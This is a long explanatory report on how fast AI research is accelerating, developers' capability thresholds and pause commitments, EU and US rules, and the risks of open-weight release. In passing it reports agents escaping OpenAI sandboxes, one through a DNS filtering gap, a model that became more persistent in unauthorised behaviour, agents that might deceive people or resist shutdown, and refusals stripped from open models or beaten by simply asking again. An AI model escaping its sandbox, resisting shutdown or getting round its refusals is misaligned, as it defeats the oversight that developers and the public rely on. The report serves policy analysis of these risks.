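METR gets a lower figure when it includes other developers' models, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up since then, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

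METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it guessed that AI assistance was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding Anthropic back. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic has therefore not met the substitution criterion.

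The acceleration criterion is much harder to judge. If the 95% interval captured all the uncertainty, there would be roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was at least two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. In the filing for its share sale in November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the criterion.

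Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but the redacted material includes the reasons for attributing 80% of the speed-up to AI, and that attribution determines whether the criterion is met.

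*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, after it introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that jump to AI research assistants, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. Each company may simply have had a one-time gain from the same advance, Anthropic later than OpenAI.

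If reasoning training caused the jump, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new, constant rate. If AI assistance is the main cause and its effects compound, progress should keep speeding up. Another year of data should help distinguish these explanations, but a developer that waited for it could be far past the threshold by then.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the speed of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra sets out why, and Anthropic's illustration of threefold growth in both computation and algorithms makes the steps easy to follow:

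1. If training computation still grows threefold a year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for effective compute to grow 81-fold (3 × 27).
2. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast as before.
3. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling it without more computing power for experiments takes nine times as much labour.

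Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times as much labour, allowing for some uncertainty. She raises the estimate for today to about ten times because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. She compares this to every researcher doing ten days of work each day, which is worth more than hiring nine colleagues for each researcher, since large teams have to coordinate.

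The third step matters most. Tripling algorithmic progress would take about five times as much labour if labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and 39 times as much if the exponent were 0.3. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which seems to support Cotra's figure, but METR warned in its May review that people find it hard to judge such gains. Kwa (2026), also of METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code is as good as before. Both estimates suggest a large gain, but neither is precise enough to show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

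### OpenAI's figures on research tasks

OpenAI measured something more direct, namely how often its agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the November results:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

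These figures count tasks that agents completed without human intervention. Staff changed which tasks they delegated during the period, so part of the increase may come from better choices. Performance varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

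A success rate of 46% is far too low to replace a research team. If a project had ten such tasks with independent results, agents would complete all ten on the first attempt only 0.04% of the time. If people checked the work and asked for retries, the same agents could still save a lot of time. Agent use rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, although this measures activity, not useful results.

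Researchers also complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that continues, human judgement may not remain a bottleneck for long. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautioned that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

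The evidence from the two companies is fairly consistent and suggests that AI is speeding up research substantially while people still direct it. The acceleration criterion may therefore be met well before the substitution criterion. A developer that treated full replacement as the only danger sign would have missed this speedup.

### The case for precaution

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general argument for precaution in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if physics had allowed anyone to build a nuclear bomb from common materials, a few malicious people could have destroyed many cities. Humanity avoided this through luck, since nobody knew beforehand how hard such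 weapons would be to make. Bostrom argues that a world with weak policing, weak global governance and many different motives could not survive a black ball. His remedies include much stronger surveillance and international control, which he acknowledges would carry serious dangers.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, applies the precautionary principle to AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that highly capable agents could deceive people and resist being shut down in pursuit of goals that nobody intended. It proposes developing "Scientist AI" instead, a system that explains and predicts the world without acting in it. Scientist AI would keep many of the benefits, such as faster science, and could also help supervise agents.

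The argument depends mainly on irreversibility. People usually make a new technology safe by learning from accidents, but they cannot learn from an accident that ends their control over the technology. A developer that waits unnecessarily loses some time and income but can resume later. METR's findings strengthen the argument because people may have less time to notice a mistake if AI research is accelerating.

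Some people in the field see an urgent need to slow or pause AI development. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. People can support precaution without thinking disaster is inevitable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry in September to slow down, although he had warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) against treating AI risk in a "quasi-religious way".

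### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods. New AI methods may appear quickly, but organisations adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

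Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. In their view, a system becomes powerful only when people give it access to money, machines or important decisions, and they can limit that access through permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Asking what a system a thousand times more capable would do is then the wrong starting point, because the answer depends on what people have allowed it to control.

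They favour resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from many kinds of harm without predicting which will happen. Examples include fixing software faults faster, reporting AI incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They object to drastic precaution mainly because it can increase risk. If governments allow only a few companies to build advanced AI, those companies become single points of failure and gain a great deal of power, and fewer outsiders can study the technology or defend against it. If the feared system is never built, society will have suffered these harms without any benefit.

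Responding to Anthropic's figures on automation, Narayanan says that delegating tasks to AI is several steps short of recursive self-improvement. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. Relying on people for that work slows progress and gives them regular opportunities to intervene.

METR's assessment is consistent with this view, because it measured progress on well-specified tasks, which Narayanan expects AI to take over. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that AI research will speed up only slightly while people remain involved. Commercial pressure may also weaken a human bottleneck, since the first company to remove it could gain an advantage.

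Resilience also has limits. Some maintainers could not keep up with the flaws that Anthropic's open-source scan found. A society that waits for a dangerous capability to appear before strengthening its defences may have too little time, so resilience requires some precaution. It also offers little protection against harm from which nobody can recover.

The choice between resilience and precaution therefore depends on the kind of harm. Resilience is a reasonable main strategy against fraud or most network attacks, because victims can recover and defenders can learn. The case for precaution is stronger when the risk is an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. The two sides also agree on more than their general positions suggest. Narayanan thinks fully autonomous self-improvement is the point at which humans could lose control, and considers it a better target for regulation than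 compute thresholds or superintelligence. A rule that people must review each new generation of models before it helps to build the next would fit both positions.

### When tiny probabilities dominate

Some arguments for precaution multiply a very small probability by an enormous loss. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom considered a future in which 10¹⁶ people eventually live on Earth. Reducing the chance of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Likewise, even a one in a trillion chance of extinction would count as 10,000 expected deaths, compared with 0.008 if only the roughly eight billion people alive today counted. Almost any precaution would then seem worthwhile, however weak the evidence for the danger.

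This problem is called Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for a wallet. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, they can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet seem rational. An assessor who reasons this way can be pushed into any policy by whoever imagines the largest disaster.

One reply is that the main AI risks are not tiny. The median expert in the biological risk survey put the annual chance of a major epidemic above 1% if AI had certain capabilities. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. However, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no adequate method supports such figures for extinction, because there are no comparable past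 cases and no well-tested theory to calculate them from. If they are right, a forecast of 1% may be no better supported than one of 0.001%.

Another reply is that tiny probabilities can count both for and against the same action. Delaying AI might prevent one catastrophe but allow another by delaying a vaccine or defence that would have stopped it. When the chances are around one in a trillion, nobody can tell which is larger, so the vast numbers at stake on each side don't help us decide. This reply is weaker when there is a specific threat model with evidence for its steps, because the two sides are then no longer equally speculative.

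An assessor could also ignore any probability below a fixed level, such as one in a million, but the result would then depend on how finely the assessor divides the risk. If a 1% risk is split evenly among 20,000 separate routes, each route has a one in two million chance, and the assessor would ignore them all. The cut-off therefore has to apply to the total risk of a decision.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that an unlikely risk can be credible, but warns developers against becoming too speculative. An assessor can calculate the expected harm twice, once with future generations and once without. If a precaution is worthwhile in both cases, the dispute over tiny probabilities does not affect the case for it. If it is worthwhile only when trillions of possible future lives count, the assessor should tell decision-makers that they are relying on a contested moral assumption as well as a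 forecast.

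## What developers and laws require when a threshold is near

Most frontier safety frameworks use if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the developer must have specific safeguards in place or stop training or releasing the model.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives a typical example of these requirements. Its cyber tier covers a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities. The security must come first because thieves could steal the model before its release.

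The draft also shows how quickly models can reach a distant tier. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of about 17 hours on METR's own mix of software and security tasks, so models probably reached this tier within a year.

A developer therefore needs an earlier trigger as well. In 2025 Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, set below the critical level. Google thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards, which is what an early trigger should prompt. But *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objects that Google alone decided how to set the threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do about it.

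### How Anthropic's commitment changed

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate. So the promise had been conditional for 16 months when Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Williams and Freund note that many people still thought it was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

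Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The table summarises three of the thresholds as worded in February 2026.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as today's | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
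| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend these protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with level 4 security on RAND's scale |
| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and risk reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers teams backed by powerful states, malicious employees and the AI itself |

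Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic would wait until its own measures matched theirs.

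Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely case. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but outsiders can't hold it to a pause it hasn't committed to.

### Does it help if one developer stops?

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. The public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one of them stops, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models.

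This argument depends on how much the rivals' risk would rise if Anthropic stopped. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's next model would add a 1% chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models 3%, for a total of about 4%. If Anthropic stopped and the rivals' risk stayed the same, the total would fall to 3%. Stopping would increase the total only if the rivals' risk rose above 4%. That could happen if they relied heavily on Anthropic's research or example, but Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of the effect.

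Stopping could also lead rivals to act more safely. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have led others to act. They doubt that calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending the release would have the same effect.

Williams and Freund still prefer the new policy to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept its promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise but used the exception, it would have had a reason to play down the risk its own models added. They think it was better to drop the promise openly, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

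This is a good argument for honesty, but it does not justify how little Anthropic promised instead. Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals, or to board approval for models above a certain capability level. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

Anthropic has since proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on missile treaties. The leading companies would have to take part and show that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the call is genuine and thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed.

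### What OpenAI and Google say about rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also account for competitors that take fewer precautions. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it could lower its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that a rival had a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI said this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

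Google DeepMind was vaguer, saying in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google's current framework also lets the company consider a rival's less protected model when deciding whether a release is acceptable.

OpenAI's clause is the more demanding of the two because outsiders can check whether OpenAI announced a change and kept its safeguards stronger than a rival's. But that comparison is easy to satisfy if the rival has almost no safeguards, so the condition about overall risk is the main constraint, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

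### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI announced its first training pause of the year on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for training and testing. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) says the pause covered only part of the company's training.

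A second escape followed on 20 September, when an agent used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach a public chatbot outside its sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its latest models, while ChatGPT continued as normal.

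OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

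On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to areas such as alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

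In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. The postponement could plausibly be that much shorter than the delay because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments and other companies are still training models. If the estimate is right, the delay will reduce risk mainly through whatever Anthropic improves in the meantime.

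### Did a written threshold cause any of them?

None of these decisions clearly followed from a threshold written in advance. The closest is OpenAI's September pause, which the company announced in "Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities". Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI paused after an escape, not a test result, and it made resuming depend on its own confidence.

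Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard for the next generation of models, so it did not set that standard long in advance. Anthropic had also promised to delay when it has a clear lead, but that promise probably did not apply, since Amodei described the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

Decisions like these can respond to dangers that no threshold covers, such as a gap in a sandbox, but nobody outside the company can predict them or rely on them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier Anthropic slowdown that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. Written thresholds have led developers to add safeguards, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4, but there is much less evidence that they can make a developer stop.

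### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced general-purpose models. They can follow the Code of Practice to help show that they comply, or show it another way. The Code's chairs expected these duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

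The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to define measurable tiers based on capabilities for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The company must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier.

The Code requires companies to use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. OpenAI's governance framework has no tiers for manipulation, so it does not appear to meet the Code's requirement.

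The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and use forecasts made jointly with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

When it decides whether a risk is acceptable, the company has to include a safety margin for three kinds of error:

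- The model may improve after the assessment.
- The tests may have missed some of its abilities, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- People may get around the safeguards.

The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. A company could defend a threefold or twentyfold margin in effective compute if it explained why that margin was appropriate.

Under the if-then rule, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must act before it proceeds. It may have to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, and then repeat the assessment. The duty begins before a model crosses a threshold, but the company decides what counts as acceptable.

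Developers of open-weight models get no general exemption and must assess the same risks as other developers. They must also use safeguards that resist removal through fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to distribute the model. The Code suggests keeping the weights private at first as one safeguard.

The rules on protecting weights from theft no longer apply once a company has published the weights, and they do not apply to a model less capable than some open-weight model. The second exemption makes sense if thieves could download a better model instead. But a model that ranks lower overall can still be more capable in a dangerous area, so the company should compare dangerous abilities separately.

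### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they use thresholds to identify catastrophic capabilities, and to review it every year. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The similar line in OpenAI's governance framework likely comes from this definition.

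New York's law is close to California's. The governor signed the final version on 27 March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, and all frontier developers will have to publish a report before releasing a new model (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The final version cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

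| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Requires a tier not yet reached | Yes, under the Code | No | No |
| Who receives reports | The EU's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

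SB 53 also makes some voluntary promises enforceable, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. That gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. A company could therefore abandon an ambitious promise in a voluntary document without breaking the commitments in its legal compliance document.

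Congress has passed no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the publication Transformer, describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

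### Who checks the assessment

Under all these rules, the developer makes the first assessment. The European Code provides the strongest outside check. It generally requires independent evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator, as the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The developer also sends the AI Office a report with almost no redactions, including the safety margins and the conditions that would invalidate the developer's conclusion. But the Code does not require the office to approve a model before release.

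The European Commission can demand information, test a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the two American state laws, officials receive reports and the attorney general can seek penalties, but neither law requires an independent test of the developer's conclusion.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate research. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements. Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help set the thresholds as well, because food and drug companies are not the only judges of their own products' safety.

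If an assessment turns out to be wrong, the European Code requires the company to update its report and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. The company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten. These deadlines help limit further damage from a hosted model, but they are much less useful if the first incident is a pandemic or if thousands of people have already downloaded the weights.

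Under SB 53, a developer that follows every procedure but wrongly concludes that its model is below a threshold may still comply with the law and face no penalty. The law punishes developers that break their own frameworks, fail to report or make misleading statements, but it makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's heaviest duties.

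Other governments are less prepared. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August. Most had institutions responsible for AI, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without such reports, a regulator may not learn that an assessment was wrong until the same mistake has caused harm somewhere else.

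## How unreached thresholds bear on open release

A developer that misjudges a hosted model can still switch it off. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A similar order could not disable copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The assessment of an open-weight model therefore has to cover whatever anyone may later do with it.

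### What changes when the weights are public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) identifies five ways in which open models differ from closed ones. More people can get open models, users can customise them more freely and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw them or see how people use them. Both the benefits and the dangers of open release come from these properties.

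Once a developer gives up control over access, the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users can remove. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards removed. Only one person needs the skill to make such a version, because everyone else can download it. Some attackers may not need a modified version. In tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the testers dealt with DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals of hacking tasks by asking again.

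Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

Other people can also make the model more capable, so a model below a threshold on the day of release may cross it later. Suppose better prompting, tools and fine-tuning have the same effect as tripling effective compute each year. A developer that retests its hosted model every six months then needs a safety margin of 1.7 times in effective compute. A developer that publishes weights needs a margin of 27 times if they stay useful to attackers for three years. If scores on a dangerous-capability test rise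 by 20 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and a score of 80% is dangerous, the developer could host a model that scores up to about 75% but should publish only one that scores below about 51%.

Three years may be too long, since attackers will switch to a better open model if one appears. A one-year margin would be threefold, which puts the limit at about 70%. In either case, the limit is lower for publication than for hosting. Tse and colleagues likewise want more cautious triggers for open models, because these models have no access safeguards to reduce the risk.

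### What open weights make possible

Some safety research is impossible without the weights. For instance, researchers studying open models found they could remove a model's refusals by changing a single direction in its internal activity. Published weights also let scientists repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues note that some research needs the training data too.

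Defenders can run an open model inside their own network and adapt it to their systems. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks the defensive benefit is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do.

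Open models also put pressure on prices. In AISI's tests, a long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Some critics fear that free substitutes will destroy the investment needed to build better models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers who switch have decided the best models are not worth the extra price, which is ordinary competition. Open models do little to reduce concentration further up the supply chain, such as in the market for AI chips.

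Control over data and equipment matters most to people whom large companies serve badly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone.

Both of these models are far from any threshold for weapons or cyberattacks. A rule that held back only models close to such a threshold would therefore preserve most of the benefits for privacy and local use. Research and defence would lose more, because people in those fields often need the most capable models.

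### The marginal-risk framework

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it. They illustrate the steps with the use of AI to find security flaws in software, as things stood in early 2024:

1. **Identify the threat.** Specify the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. Here the attackers range from individual hackers to states.
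2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** Attackers had long used automatic tools to search for flaws, and they need to find only one while defenders have to fix them all.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies run the same tools on their own software, protect their systems in layers and pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. A closed model might not have stopped them anyway, because its developer cannot easily tell an attacker from a legitimate tester.
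5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk.** Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their advantage and invest in using it.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but the same steps led them to the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open models let people without any skill produce them in large numbers. Victims had already suffered, and the models could run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the models from spreading, and that platforms should act against specially adapted versions and the images.

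The framework explains the disagreement among earlier studies, which often addressed different parts of the question. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies and found that six left at least one step of the framework incomplete.

The answers can go out of date quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. This was a research experiment rather than a real attack, but it undermines the assumption that defenders have time to install a fix once they have written it.

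Nobody can collect the evidence required in step 4 for a threshold that no model has reached, so an assessor has to use conditional estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, safeguards that included keeping the weights private lowered the estimated annual chance of a major epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. The first open release with this capability could therefore raise that chance by up to 0.85 points. The increase would probably be smaller, because the safeguards also included a law on screening DNA orders, which would still apply. If an equally capable open model were already available, another release would add almost no risk.

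Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release, cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of, and does not make developers and online platforms coordinate their defences.

### Does a rising baseline permit unlimited risk?

The most common objection to marginal risk is the rising baseline described earlier, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a "boiling frog" problem. This is particularly serious for open weights because nobody can withdraw an earlier release, so the capability available to attackers can only go up.

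How fast the total risk grows depends on the rule. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe starts at 0.3%, and every developer adds as much risk as the rule allows:

| Rule | After 10 releases | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each release may add 10% to the current risk | 0.8% | 2.0% | 13.6% |
| Each release may add 0.05 percentage points | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Total risk may not exceed 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

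The first rule produces exponential growth. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns about this growth and therefore rejects comparing a developer's new open model with its previous one. The second rule is better, but it still sets no upper limit. A developer could get around it by splitting one large improvement into several small releases, as the blog post *marginal risk is bs* points out. If ten companies each follow the rule, the total rises ten times as fast as it would with one.

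The objection is correct about any rule that limits only the increase in risk. But marginal risk still matters, because if an equally dangerous model is already available to everyone, withholding another protects nobody and gives up its benefits. The Frontier Model Forum worries that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while less careful ones carry on, although it accepts that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep".

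As with capability thresholds, developers should measure total risk against a fixed baseline and report marginal risk separately. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use. It recommends that they state which kind they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

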